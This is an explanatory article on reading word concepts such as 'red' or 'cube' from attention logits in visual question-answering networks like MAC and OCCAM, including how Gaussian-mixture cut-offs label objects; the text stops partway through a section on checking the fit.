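# Extracting human-readable concepts from attention in visual question-answering networks

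## How visual question-answering networks use attention

A visual question answering (VQA) network receives an image and a written question about it, then chooses an answer, usually from a fixed list. Its training data can consist of only images, questions and correct answers, without labels that show which object is red or that "red" is a colour. A network that answers well must still have somehow associated the word with the look of red things. Extracting concepts from the network means finding such associations and expressing them in a form that people can check. One place to search is the network's attention, the mechanism that gives some parts of an image more influence on the answer than others.

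### Two datasets

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduces a dataset of the same name and gives "What color is the thing right of the red sphere?" as an example question. To answer it, a person would find the red sphere, look at the object on its right and name that object's colour. They would need to know what both "red" and "sphere" mean to answer reliably, even though neither word appears in the answer.

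CLEVR consists of 100,000 computer-rendered scenes, each with three to ten objects, and about a million machine-written questions. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours, which makes 96 possible kinds. Objects have four possible spatial relations (left, right, behind, in front), which Johnson and colleagues define by position on the ground plane relative to the camera's line of sight. They also keep a small margin between the centres of any two objects so that fewer relations are ambiguous. Shapes, colours and materials have synonyms, so a cube may also be called a "block".

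Many questions in earlier VQA datasets could be answered without using the image. If most questions about the ground come with pictures of snow, for example, "snow" is usually right. Johnson and colleagues therefore balanced the answers within each family of questions in CLEVR. A model given only the question scored close to chance on questions about attributes (about 12.5% for the eight colours and 33.3% for the three shapes). This makes CLEVR useful for concept extraction, because a network that answers colour questions accurately must be taking the colour from the image. Each CLEVR question also comes with a small program that spells out the steps to its answer (keep the red things, keep the spheres, go right, report the colour). Some VQA systems train on these programs, but the networks described below do not.

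GQA is the harder counterpart to CLEVR. Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, generated 22.7 million questions about 113,018 photographs, such as "Is the bowl to the right of the green apple?" They used scene graphs, annotations that list the objects in a photograph, one to three attributes for each object, and the relations between objects. GQA has a vocabulary of 3,097 words and 1,878 possible answers, against 28 in CLEVR. It also reflects real-world regularities, such as most tomatoes being red, although Hudson and Manning balanced the answers to make guessing less effective. In 2019 a model that never saw the image answered about 41% of the questions correctly, and humans answered 89.3% correctly. *VL-JEPA* (2025) still uses GQA as one of four benchmarks for testing a recent model's question answering.

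### From scores to attention weights

A neural network handles words and images as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each word in the question has a vector, as does each region of the image or, in some networks, each object. Training adjusts these vectors and the operations on them. The individual numbers have no agreed meaning, so concepts are difficult to read directly from them.

Attention compares vectors and produces a score for each candidate. The raw score is the attention logit. The softmax function then turns the logits of all candidates into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. For candidate j with logit aⱼ, the weight is

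αⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ),

where the sum runs over all candidates. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a network scores three objects for the phrase "red sphere" and gives the red sphere a logit of 4, a grey cube 1 and a blue cylinder 0. The weights come out at 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The network then averages the three object vectors in those proportions, so the result is very nearly the vector of the red sphere.

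Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax weights unchanged, because the weights depend only on the differences between logits. Three objects with equal logits therefore get weights of one third each, whether they all fit a word (logits of 4) or all fail to fit it (logits of −4). This makes the logits more useful than the weights for finding out whether a given object is red, rather than whether it is redder than the other objects.

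### One step of a MAC network

*Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) introduced the MAC (memory, attention and composition) network. The network answers a question in a fixed number of steps, twelve in the main experiments. Each step uses a cell of the same design, which passes two vectors to the next cell. The control vector c represents what the current step is about, and the memory vector m holds the result so far.

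Before the first step, an input unit converts the question and the image into vectors. One network processes the question in both directions and produces a vector xₛ for each word s and a vector q for the whole question. A separate learned transformation for each step i turns q into a version qᵢ suited to that step. An existing image-recognition network, ResNet101, supplies features for a 14 by 14 grid of image regions, and two further layers turn these into a vector kⱼ of 512 numbers for each region j.

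Marois, Jayram and colleagues (2018) present the MAC cell's equations alongside their own simplified version in *On transfer learning using a MAC model variant*. The original equations, with additive constants omitted, use W and w for learned weights, a semicolon for joining two vectors end to end, and ⊙ for multiplying two vectors element by element.

The control unit selects question words:

uᵢ = W₁(cᵢ₋₁ ; qᵢ)

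eᵢₛ = w₂ · (uᵢ ⊙ xₛ)

cᵢ = Σₛ βᵢₛ xₛ, where the weights βᵢₛ are the softmax of the logits eᵢₛ over all words.

The first line combines the previous step's control vector with the question. The second compares the result with each word and gives one logit per word. The third takes a weighted average of the word vectors, so the new control vector is always a blend of the question's words.

The read unit scores the image regions:

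Iᵢⱼ = (W₃mᵢ₋₁) ⊙ (W₄kⱼ)

I′ᵢⱼ = W₅(Iᵢⱼ ; kⱼ)

aᵢⱼ = w₆ · (cᵢ ⊙ I′ᵢⱼ)

rᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ kⱼ, where the weights αᵢⱼ are the softmax of the logits aᵢⱼ over all regions.

The first line relates each region to the memory, so "right of the red sphere" can depend on a sphere found earlier. The second line adds the region's own vector back, since a step may need information unrelated to the previous result. The third line compares the result with the control vector to give the region's attention logit. The last line averages the region vectors into a single vector rᵢ, the information retrieved.

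The write unit updates the memory:

mᵢ = W₇(rᵢ ; mᵢ₋₁)

Hudson and Manning describe two optional additions to the cell. One lets the cell use the memories from all earlier steps. The other is a gate that computes a number between 0 and 1 from the control vector and keeps that fraction of the old memory, which lets the cell skip a step on an easy question. After the last step, an output unit uses the final memory and q to pick one of the 28 answers.

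In an ideal run on the example question, the control vector in one step consists mostly of "red" and "sphere", the read unit gives the sphere's regions high logits, and the memory takes on the sphere's features. In a later step, "right" dominates the control vector, and the read unit combines it with the remembered sphere to favour the regions to the sphere's right. The output unit then only has to extract the colour of the object in memory. Hudson and Manning publish attention maps from real runs that look much like this. In one, the attention moves from a green ball to the red cylinder on its left and then to a yellow cylinder, skipping other red rubber objects in the scene. These are selected examples, so they show that the pattern occurs but not how often.

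### Why word meanings might show up in this attention

Many VQA networks merge question and image early by adding or multiplying their vectors and passing on the result, which makes it hard to tell which part of a vector came from the word "red" and which from the picture. Hudson and Manning designed the MAC cell to prevent this. Its read unit multiplies the control vector with image features to compute logits, but immediately reduces the product to a single number per region. The memory then receives an average of region vectors that have not been mixed with the question. The word "red" can therefore affect the memory only by changing which regions go into the average or, through the gate, how much of the old memory is kept.

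They introduced the restriction to improve generalisation and make the network more transparent. It also matters for concept extraction, because if a word can affect the outcome almost solely by favouring some regions over others, what the network has learned about the word's visual meaning should appear in the scores it assigns to regions.

The separation is incomplete, because the output unit receives the question vector directly to handle questions containing information with no counterpart in the image. Hudson and Manning trained a version without this route, and it still reached 97.8% on CLEVR, against 98.9% for the full network. The route is therefore dispensable when training data are plentiful, though a network that has it may well use it. With a tenth of the training data, removing it lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Merging control and memory into one vector lowered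 accuracy on the full dataset to 93.9%. Replacing the selected words with the whole question vector lowered it to 80.7%, so word-by-word selection evidently contributes substantially to accuracy.

The scores for a word may not follow the word's ordinary meaning. Marois and colleagues trained MAC on a variant of CLEVR in which every cube was grey, blue, brown or yellow and every cylinder was red, green, purple or cyan. When they tested it on scenes with the two palettes swapped, accuracy fell from 96.88% to 79.54%. In one failure, the question asked for the shape of a grey cylinder. The attention landed on the correct object, with "gray" prominent among the selected words, but the network answered "cube". Its training scenes contained no grey cylinders, and it had not learned to separate grey from cubes. Attention can therefore land on the right object even when the network has confused the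 concepts involved. How well a network separates concepts depends partly on whether doing so helps it answer questions about its training scenes.

In an ordinary run, the control vector blends several words, so an attention map produced by "red" and "sphere" together does not show what each word contributes.

### From grid regions to objects: OCCAM

The original MAC network assigns an attention logit to each square of a grid. A large cube covers several squares, and one square may contain the edges of two objects, so an object doesn't always have a single logit of its own. Using a grid also seems to make attention less precise. In their work on GQA, Hudson and Manning found that about 80% of attention fell on the image region that a question or its answer referred to when the network used features of detected objects, compared with 43% when it used grid features.

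Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Visual Reasoning via Induced Symbolic Space*, a paper presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2021, rebuilt the network around whole objects. They called the result OCCAM, for object-centric compositional attention model. The MAC-style reasoning steps stay, and the image side changes:

1. A separate detector, Mask R-CNN, draws a box around every object in the picture.
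2. ResNet34, a smaller relative of the network that MAC used, computes a map of image features. Averaging the whole map gives one global vector for the picture.
3. OCCAM joins the global vector to the features at every position of the map, and three convolution layers (which combine each position with its neighbours) fuse the two.
4. It lays each object's box over the fused map and averages the features inside, which leaves one vector per object.

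The read unit now produces one logit per object. Each picture has twelve slots for object vectors, and empty vectors fill the unused slots, so the network can attend to an empty vector when a step has nothing to retrieve. According to Wang and colleagues, the control unit averages word vectors that carry no information from neighbouring words, so "red" has the same vector in every question. Researchers can therefore give the read unit a single word's vector instead of the usual average and examine the resulting logits.

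The global vector is meant to capture relations between objects. On CLEVR, OCCAM receives no coordinates, and an object's features alone contain little information about what is to its left. Wang and colleagues report that adding the global vector raised accuracy from 99.0% to 99.4%. They take this as a sign that context is important, though a gain of 0.4 points is modest support. For GQA, they used the dataset's own object features and added the coordinates of each box.

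OCCAM reached 99.4% accuracy on CLEVR in 2021, compared with 98.9% for MAC in 2018. This gap deserves little weight, because when Marois and colleagues retrained MAC, its accuracy was 96.17%, 2.7 points below the 2018 figure. OCCAM's accuracy was also not the highest, since *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025) lists NS-VQA, a 2018 system that had the question programs to learn from, at 99.8%. On GQA's test questions, OCCAM reached 56.2% and MAC 54.1%, both far below human accuracy.

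Wang and colleagues credit the gains to placing attention on objects, but trainable image features may account for most of the improvement. A version of OCCAM with fixed ResNet101 features scored 97.9%, below the original MAC, and the score rose to 99.0% once the features could change during training. This hardly matters for extracting concepts, where object vectors are useful because each attention score belongs to a specific object in the image.

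### Transformers, attention heads and probes

Vision-language models (VLMs), transformers that take images and text as input and produce text, have since replaced networks of this kind. Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025) report in *NePTune* that one VLM, InternVL2.5, correctly answered 90.25% of CLEVR questions, and 98.26% of those asking for an attribute, without fine-tuning on the dataset.

A transformer is a network of stacked layers that use attention to combine information from different pieces of the input, such as parts of words or patches of an image. MAC computes one attention map over the image per step, whereas each transformer layer computes many in parallel. Each map is computed by a separate attention head, which has its own pattern of weights. Heads can specialise without being designed to. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes an early analysis of the language model BERT,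 in which some heads linked verbs to their direct objects and others linked nouns to their determiners, with over 75% accuracy.

Unlike Hudson and Manning's MAC, VLMs do not keep the question separate from the image. Kamali and Kordjamshidi write that such models learn concepts implicitly and store them in their weights. Wang and colleagues thought that pretrained transformers answer better but make concepts difficult to extract, though they ran no experiment to test this.

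Researchers usually use probes to find out what information a network's internal vectors contain. A standard probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from those vectors while the network stays fixed (Belinkov 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). If the classifier can tell red objects from others, the vectors carry information about redness in an accessible form. Probes also work on single attention heads. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) applies them to the heads of image generators to test which ones register whether a requested concept is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the method's most productive years to 2016–2019. A network can hold information that it never uses, and they urge researchers to consider carefully what the mere presence of information implies.

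### What has to be extracted

Wang and colleagues aim to extract three kinds of concept. Property words describe one object, like "red" or "cube". Relation words describe how one object relates to another, like "left" or "behind". Super concepts are categories, such as colour or shape, in which each object has exactly one value.

A concept here consists of a set of words that express it ("cube", "cubes", "block", "blocks") and a rule that takes an object's vector and returns 1 if the concept applies and 0 if it does not. The method must find both. For a relation, the rule takes two object vectors, and their order matters. If the rules are good enough, the network should be able to answer questions using their outputs in place of the image.

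The training data contain no concept labels. They do not state which objects are red, that a block is a cube, or that red and blue are both colours. The method does start with some information: the detector supplies the boxes, ResNet34 is pretrained on a large collection of labelled photographs, and Wang and colleagues assume that every concept has a word among the nouns and adjectives of the training questions. A standard probe for "red" would also start from objects that people had already labelled red or not red, but this method has to get those labels from the trained network's attention logits.

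## Reading property words from the attention on objects

After OCCAM has learned to answer questions, Wang and colleagues give its read unit a single word, such as "red", and record the attention logit of every object in the picture. If the network has learned what "red" looks like, red objects should get high logits and other objects low ones.

### The single-word query

The query is written

R(vs, c_w, m₀).

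R is the part of the read unit before the softmax, so it outputs a list of logits, one per object. The picture's object vectors are vs, and the word vector c_w for the word w replaces the control vector. The network starts every question with the memory vector m₀, which it learns in training and which is the same for all pictures and questions.

Using c_w removes the influence of the question's other words, and using m₀ removes the influence of objects found in earlier steps. Researchers don't have to choose which reasoning step to query, because all of OCCAM's steps share the same read-unit weights.

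With c_w and m₀ in place, the term W₃m₀ in the read-unit equations is constant, so each equation only multiplies the numbers in an object's vector vⱼ by fixed amounts and adds them up. As they stand, the three equations for the logit therefore collapse into one weighted sum:

aⱼ = g_w · vⱼ + b_w.

The word, m₀ and the trained weights determine the list of numbers g_w, and b_w is the sum of the additive constants. A standard linear probe for "red" has the same form, but here g_w is a by-product of training on questions and answers.

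For each question in the dataset, Wang and colleagues pick out the candidate words, query each one on the accompanying picture, and add the resulting logits to that word's pool. They query "purple" only on pictures whose question contains the word. The pool for "purple" probably includes more purple objects than a random sample would, since a question about "the purple cube" needs a purple cube in the picture.

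### Four objects and two words

Suppose a picture contains a red cube, a red sphere, a blue cube and a grey cylinder. The logits below are invented, and the weights are their softmax, rounded to two places.

| Object | Logit for "red" | Weight for "red" | Logit for "cube" | Weight for "cube" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 4 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Red sphere | 4 | 0.50 | −3 | 0.00 |
| Blue cube | −2 | 0.00 | 3 | 0.50 |
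| Grey cylinder | −3 | 0.00 | −2 | 0.00 |

For this picture alone, the weights would work as well as the logits. But removing the red sphere raises the red cube's weight for "red" from 0.50 to 1.00, although the cube is no redder than before. If the red cube is removed too, the weights of the two remaining objects must still sum to one, so the blue cube gets 0.73 and the grey cylinder 0.27, although neither is red.

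The blue cube now has a higher weight for "red" than the red cube had in the full picture, so no single cut-off on the weights can sort both correctly. Any cut-off between −2 and 4 on the logits gets every object right. (In OCCAM the logits themselves would probably move a little when an object disappeared, because each object vector contains some information about the whole picture.)

### What the softmax discards

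Split attention was a known problem in VQA before OCCAM. *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering* (Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, 2018) compares a picture of one cat with a picture made of two copies of it. The single cat gets an attention weight of 1, and the two copies get 0.5 each. Averaging the two copies produces the same vector as the single cat, so the count is lost. The paper introduces a counting component that works from the attention map itself, without forcing the weights to sum to one. It beat a strong baseline by 6.6% on a difficult counting test. The paper also notes that detectors often draw two boxes around one object. Duplicate boxes also split the attention weight, but each box keeps its own logit.

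Pictures with nothing red in them raise a different difficulty, because the attention weights must still sum to one even when no object is relevant. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that when nothing relevant is available to a language model, its attention can pile up on a few tokens (the pieces of text the model processes), often the first ones. In an experiment in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026), a small softmax model put nearly all its weight on the first position whenever the task required no action, while a version with unnormalised attention did the task about as well and put almost no weight there. High attention to an irrelevant item can therefore come purely from the requirement that weights sum to one.

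OCCAM's empty slots partly solve this problem. An empty slot holds a vector of zeros, so by the equation above its logit is always b_w. If objects that aren't red score below that, the empty slots receive most of the attention when a picture contains nothing red. But a picture with three objects has nine empty slots and one with ten objects has two, so the weights still depend on how crowded the picture is, and several red objects still have to split the attention. *SAM 3* (2025) offers a more direct solution in a model that finds the objects matching a given concept. The model computes one score for whether the concept is present in the image and another for how well each candidate object matches, then multiplies the two.

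Training does not guarantee that a logit of 2 means the same thing in two different pictures. The network's answer depends on the logits only through the softmax, so adding 5 to every logit in one picture would not change the answer. In OCCAM, such a shift could come from the global vector that contributes to every object's features. The shifts do not seem to be large, because Wang and colleagues pooled each word's logits across many pictures and found two peaks, which large shifts would have blurred together.

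Work on current vision-language models suggests that much can be lost by relying on attention weights. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. Each question listed all the possible answers. For each answer word, they measured the share of its attention to the image that fell on the object, corrected for the object's size. They then trained a small classifier on these measurements from all layers and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing).

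Attention from the object's name located the object almost perfectly, with AUCs of 1.00 and 0.96. Attention from a property word was much worse at predicting whether the word was true of the object, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.83 for colour, 0.75 to 0.78 for material and 0.67 to 0.73 for shape. The models did contain this information, since another probe recovered it from the image vectors with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.97. These results fit the idea that normalised attention is better at showing where something is than whether a description applies. But Veikherman and colleagues did not test raw logits, and their models differ from OCCAM in many other ways, so normalisation may explain only part of the gap.

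### Where the candidate words come from

The method tests words that researchers supply. Wang and colleagues take them from the nouns and adjectives in the training questions. These words still need sorting, because CLEVR's questions include "thing", which fits every object, "color" and "material", which name categories, and "same", which describes no object on its own.

The words also come already divided into property words and relation words. This division matters because a property word gets the query described above, while a relation word needs a query about a pair of objects. Wang and colleagues say they aim to identify which concepts are properties and which are relations without concept-level supervision, but their algorithm starts from the two finished lists, and they do not explain how they made them. The noun-and-adjective rule cannot fully explain the lists, since one of the four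 relation words they recover from CLEVR is "behind", a preposition. The code might have shown how they made the lists, but when a software index checked the public repository in 2025, Wang and colleagues had not updated it since December 2020, and the code was still listed as coming "soon".

This helps little with CLEVR, which has only fifteen properties and four relations, so a person could sort the words in minutes. GQA's much larger vocabulary is harder to sort, partly because many everyday words have several uses. "Orange" can be a fruit or a colour, and "glass" an object or a material. If a word has one vector regardless of context, both uses share the same query and the same pool of logits.

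*On the Efficacy of Co-Attention Transformer Layers in Visual Question Answering* (2022) tested which words guide visual attention by removing one part of speech at a time from questions about photographs and comparing the model's attention maps with human ones. Nouns mattered most, followed by prepositions and pronouns. This supports including nouns, but suggests that a strict noun-and-adjective rule would miss words that direct attention. The result may not carry over fully to CLEVR, which has only three shapes, so an adjective is often needed to single out an object.

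The method is also limited to concepts named by single words. It has no query for the concept "light blue", for example, and Wang and colleagues leave phrases to future work. The method also cannot find a visual distinction that the network has learned if no word in the questions names it.

### Objects have to be found first

An object that the detector misses gets no logit. If a box covers parts of two objects, the object vector averages features of both, so a logit for "red" may describe neither object.

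The detector also brings human labels into the system. For detection, Wang and colleagues follow *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019), whose detector was pretrained on 4,000 generated CLEVR images with annotated boxes. That work follows *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018), in which the detector learned to sort objects into 48 classes, one for each combination of shape, material and colour, such as "blue rubber cube". If OCCAM's detector was trained the same way, it had already learned most of the concepts that the method is meant to recover.

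This is less of a problem than it might seem, because OCCAM takes only the boxes from the detector. The features inside them come from ResNet34, which was not trained on those 48 classes. The labels could still have made the boxes more accurate than those from a method without labels. For GQA, the object vectors themselves come from a trained detector, Faster R-CNN, so the features that the query scores can directly contain any concepts the detector learned.

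### A word without its sentence

In normal use, the control vector is a weighted average of the question's words. A bare word is the extreme case, where one word has all the weight. Real control vectors may often come close to this extreme, since Hudson and Manning observed that their MAC network's attention was "very focused on specific terms", though they gave only examples and no frequency.

Under the read-unit equations, a single-word query isolates what the word would contribute to a real first step. For a fixed memory, the logit that an object gets from a blend of words is the same blend of its logits for the separate words. In the invented example, a control vector made half of "red" and half of "cube" gives the red cube a logit of (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5, the red sphere and the blue cube 0.5 each, and the grey cylinder −2.5. The red cube then gets 91% of the attention.

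However, training rewarded only the blends. If every question about red things said "red cube", the network could rely partly on "cube" to pick out red things and still answer correctly. This is less likely with CLEVR, because its questions combine words in many ways. It becomes more likely when some combinations never occur, as with the MAC network that had seen no grey cylinders in training and called one a cube.

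The query also depends on OCCAM's use of plain word vectors. In the original MAC network, the vector for "red" changes with the rest of the question, so there is no single c_w to insert. Hudson and Manning tried plain word vectors in 2018 and found that accuracy on CLEVR fell only from 98.9% to 98.3% with the full training set, but from 84.5% to 61.4% with a tenth of it.

The query is also unusual because it uses the starting memory, m₀, which is present only in the first step of a real run. In Hudson and Manning's published attention maps, attention tends to start at the end of the question and move backwards, and in counting questions the early steps attend to words such as "many". The network may therefore rarely attend to a property word near the beginning of a question while the memory is still m₀.

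In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common techniques for intervening on a network's internal states and found that all three produced states outside the network's normal range. Some of these departures were harmless because they did not affect later computation. Others could activate normally dormant pathways and produce behaviour that misleadingly confirmed the researcher's hypothesis. The risk is smaller for a single-word query, because researchers read the logits directly and run none of the later steps. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. A single-word query gives good evidence that the read unit can separate red objects from others, but weaker evidence that it does so while answering questions.

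A similar technique works in much larger networks. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) adds single-word concepts such as "cat" or "sky" to a transformer that generates images. These words need not appear in the prompt. They receive information from the image but pass none to the image or the prompt, so the picture stays the same. Each concept's vector is updated at every layer, which should make it closer to the next layer's usual input than a bare word vector would be. Comparing the outputs of the attention layers gave sharper maps than using the attention weights. However, the tests mostly concerned where kinds of object were, and did not cover words for colour or material.

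In both cases the researcher adds a query that the network's task did not require. Suppose a question mentions "the red sphere" and the picture contains only one sphere. The network could find it from "sphere" alone and give "red" almost no weight, yet a query for "red" might still give the sphere a high logit. Wang and colleagues use the question only to decide which words to query, and do not use the control vectors or attention maps that OCCAM produces while answering it.

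## Separating signal from noise with a two-part mixture

The query for "red" gives every object a logit, but a concept must either apply to an object or not. Each word's pool of logits has two peaks. The peak at higher logits presumably comes from objects the word fits, and the other from objects it doesn't fit. Wang and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each peak and used the boundary between the curves as the word's cut-off.

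Once the pools are complete, two steps remain:

1. For each word, fit two bell curves to the pool and find the boundary between them.
2. Go through the questions again with the same queries. Label an object 1 for a word if its logit is above the word's boundary, and 0 otherwise.

The result is a long list of triples, each with an object vector, a word and a label. For a relation word, each entry has two object vectors, and the two peaks overlap more. A question that mentions only "red" and "cube" produces no labels for "metal", but CLEVR has about ten questions per picture, so other questions supply some of the missing labels.

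### Fitting the two curves

The bell curve is the Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

N(x; μ, σ) = exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).

A two-component Gaussian mixture model treats the pool as a blend of two such curves:

f(x) = w₀ N(x; μ₀, σ₀) + w₁ N(x; μ₁, σ₁).

Here 0 stands for the negatives (objects the word does not fit) and 1 for the positives. The shares w₀ and w₁ sum to one, which leaves five unknowns.

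If the labels were available, each of these numbers would be a simple average. If the five numbers were available, the labels would be easy to work out. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with neither and alternates between the two problems. Ghojogh, Ghojogh and colleagues (2019), in *Fitting A Mixture Distribution to Data*, set out the steps for two Gaussians:

1. Guess the five numbers.
2. For each logit xᵢ, use the current numbers to compute the posterior probability that it belongs to the positives: γᵢ = w₁ N(xᵢ; μ₁, σ₁) / f(xᵢ).
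3. Re-estimate the positives' numbers, with each logit counting in proportion to its posterior: μ₁ = Σγᵢxᵢ / Σγᵢ, σ₁² = Σγᵢ(xᵢ − μ₁)² / Σγᵢ and w₁ = Σγᵢ / n, where n is the number of logits. Do the same for the negatives with 1 − γᵢ in place of γᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A logit with a 0.93 posterior probability of being positive has a weight of 0.93 in the positives' mean and 0.07 in the negatives'. EM splits the logits into two groups without any information about which objects are red. Researchers assume that the group with the higher mean contains the red objects.

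No round of EM makes the fit worse, but the result depends on the starting guess and may not be the best fit. Practitioners therefore usually run EM from several starting points and keep the best result. One component can also shrink onto a single repeated value, with a standard deviation close to zero. OCCAM's empty slots could cause this, because they all have the same logit for a given word. Wang and colleagues write the query's output as one logit per object, so they presumably left the empty slots out of the pools.

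### The boundary in a worked example

Suppose that EM has produced the following fit for "red", with all numbers invented. The negatives have mean −4, standard deviation 1.5 and share 0.8. The positives have mean 3, standard deviation 1 and share 0.2. The posterior then rises steeply over a short range of logits:

| Logit | Posterior probability that "red" fits |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.13 |
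| 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.999 |

The natural cut-off is the logit with a posterior of one half, where the two curves, each multiplied by its share, cross. If the model is right, this choice gives the fewest wrong labels overall. Wang and colleagues say only that they find the decision boundary of the two components, without giving a formula. Setting the two weighted curves equal and taking logarithms gives

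(x − μ₀)² / 2σ₀² − (x − μ₁)² / 2σ₁² = ln(w₀σ₁ / w₁σ₀).

With the numbers above, this simplifies to x² − 17.2x + 6.93 = 0, which has the roots 0.41 and 16.8. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (2019) explains that the boundary between two Gaussians is quadratic when their spreads differ and linear when they are the same. The second root appears because the negatives' curve is wider and falls more slowly, so it ends up on top again far to the right, where both curves are practically zero. The model would therefore classify an object with a logit of 17 as probably not red. Since 16.8 is almost 14 standard deviations above the positives' mean, no real logit should get there, and the root can be discarded. The useful root is the one between the two means. If neither root lies there, one component outweighs the other at both means, and the fit has probably not found two groups.

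In a pool of 10,000 logits, 2,000 would be positives and 8,000 negatives. About 0.5% of the positives (10 objects) fall below 0.41, and about 0.2% of the negatives (13 objects) fall above it, so 23 labels are wrong.

The shares have little effect on the cut-off when the peaks are this far apart. Ignoring them would move it from 0.41 to 0.11, and lowering the positives' share from 20% to 5% would move it to 0.76. This small effect is useful because red objects are probably more common in the pool for "red" than in the dataset.

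### Why each word needs its own cut-off

A word's logits are g_w · vⱼ + b_w, and the constant b_w cancels out in the softmax. Training therefore does not fix b_w, so the peaks for "red" might lie at −4 and 3 while those for "metal" lie at −9 and −2. The distance between the peaks can also vary from word to word, since it depends on the size of the numbers in g_w.

More recent work on transformers also uses a separate threshold for each concept, shared across all images or texts. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored each token (a patch of an image or a piece of text) by how well its vector matched a concept's vector. They chose the thresholds using labelled examples, whereas the mixture needs no labels.

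### Other ways to choose a cut-off

A fixed cut-off, such as zero, is the simplest alternative. Another is to take a fixed percentage of each pool, such as the top 20%. Otsu's method, published in 1979 for separating dark from light pixels, tries every possible cut-off t and keeps the one that maximises

ω₀(t) ω₁(t) [μ₀(t) − μ₁(t)]²,

where, as *Fast OTSU Thresholding Using Bisection Method* (2025) explains, the ω's are the proportions of values on each side of t and the μ's are their means. This favours two sides that are both large and far apart.

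The table below shows approximately how many wrong labels each of these rules produces per 10,000 logits, for the invented word and two variants of it. In the first variant, every logit is 5 lower. In the second, only 1% of the objects are positives.

| Rule | Original word | All logits 5 lower | Only 1% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture boundary | 23 | 23 | 6 |
| Fixed cut-off at 0 | 33 | 1,950 | 38 |
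| Top 20% | 23 | 23 | 1,900 |
| Otsu | 92 | 92 | 4,500 |

The fixed cut-off fails when the peaks move, because almost all the positives then lie below zero. Taking the top 20% works only for words that fit about 20% of the objects. In CLEVR, a colour word fits far fewer objects than a material word, so no single percentage could suit both "red" and "metal".

Otsu's method puts the cut-off for the original word at about −0.59, close to halfway between the two means, because it doesn't account for the negatives being more numerous and more spread out. It does much worse with only 1% positives, because splitting the large peak of negatives adds more to the quantity it maximises than separating the few positives does. The cut-off is then about −3.8, which labels about 45% of the negatives "red".

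This comparison favors the mixture, because the example consists of two perfect Gaussians and assumes that EM recovers them exactly. *A Generalization of Otsu's Method and Minimum Error Thresholding* (Barron, 2020) compared rules for separating ink from paper in real photographs of handwritten documents. One of them, minimum error thresholding, is closely related to the mixture boundary. It also fits one Gaussian to each side, but assigns every value wholly to one side instead of using posteriors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of findings that are true, was 60.4 out of 100, below 76.8 for a percentile rule and 87.2 for Otsu's method.

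Barron also constructed a histogram with two flat-topped blocks of unequal size and an obvious gap between them. Minimum error thresholding put the cut-off at one end of the histogram, and Otsu's method split the larger block in half. Barron's own method, which adds prior assumptions about the spread and share of each group, found the gap for a wide range of settings. It scored 88.8 on the documents after tuning on eight images. Two-Gaussian methods are therefore a good choice only when the peaks are roughly Gaussian. Wang and colleagues show histograms for CLEVR, which are the main evidence that its peaks have this shape, but they do not compare the mixture with other thresholds.

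### When the mixture misleads

The mixture can fit poorly for rare words. If a pool has 300 logits and 1% of them are positives, EM has to estimate the upper curve from three objects. It may then fit the data better by using both components to describe irregularities in the negatives, which puts the cut-off inside the lower peak. CLEVR has few words and roughly 700,000 training questions, so its pools should be large. GQA has a far larger vocabulary, and many of its words must be much rarer.

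Skewed peaks are a problem even for common words. The negatives for "red" are seven other colours, and brown or purple objects may well score higher than green ones. The lower peak could then have a long upper tail, which a single Gaussian cannot fit. *Bayesian Distance Clustering* (2018) simulated 200 values from two right-skewed groups, and a Gaussian mixture gave inaccurate probabilities of group membership. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) warns that fitting Gaussians to data with heavy tails or sharp edges may bias the results.

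A two-component fit returns two components even when there is only one group. "Thing" fits every object in CLEVR, so we would not expect its logits to form two peaks that correspond to yes and no. Any boundary between the two fitted curves would divide the objects arbitrarily. Wang and colleagues avoid this case by starting from a list of words that already excludes "thing", but someone applying the method to a new vocabulary could easily run into it.

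The two groups may also overlap too much for any cut-off to separate them. Goldberg and colleagues found this in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a vision-language model, when they compared tokens that belonged to a concept with tokens from images without it. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of the others. They could still tell whether an image contained the concept by checking for at least one very high score. For most concepts, this worked best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's tokens passed the threshold. On a set of everyday photographs, the method reached an F1 of 0.83 (out of 1), compared with 0.67 for averaging all the tokens.

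A two-Gaussian fit to such scores would probably separate the extreme tail from everything else and label most of the concept's tokens "no". That might be acceptable for deciding whether an image contains a dog, since one token is enough, but OCCAM needs a correct label for every object. Its task is easier, however, because each of its vectors averages the features of a whole object, and CLEVR's objects are simple and uniform.

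### Checking the fit

One standard check is to fit one, two and three components and compare them by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). It rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

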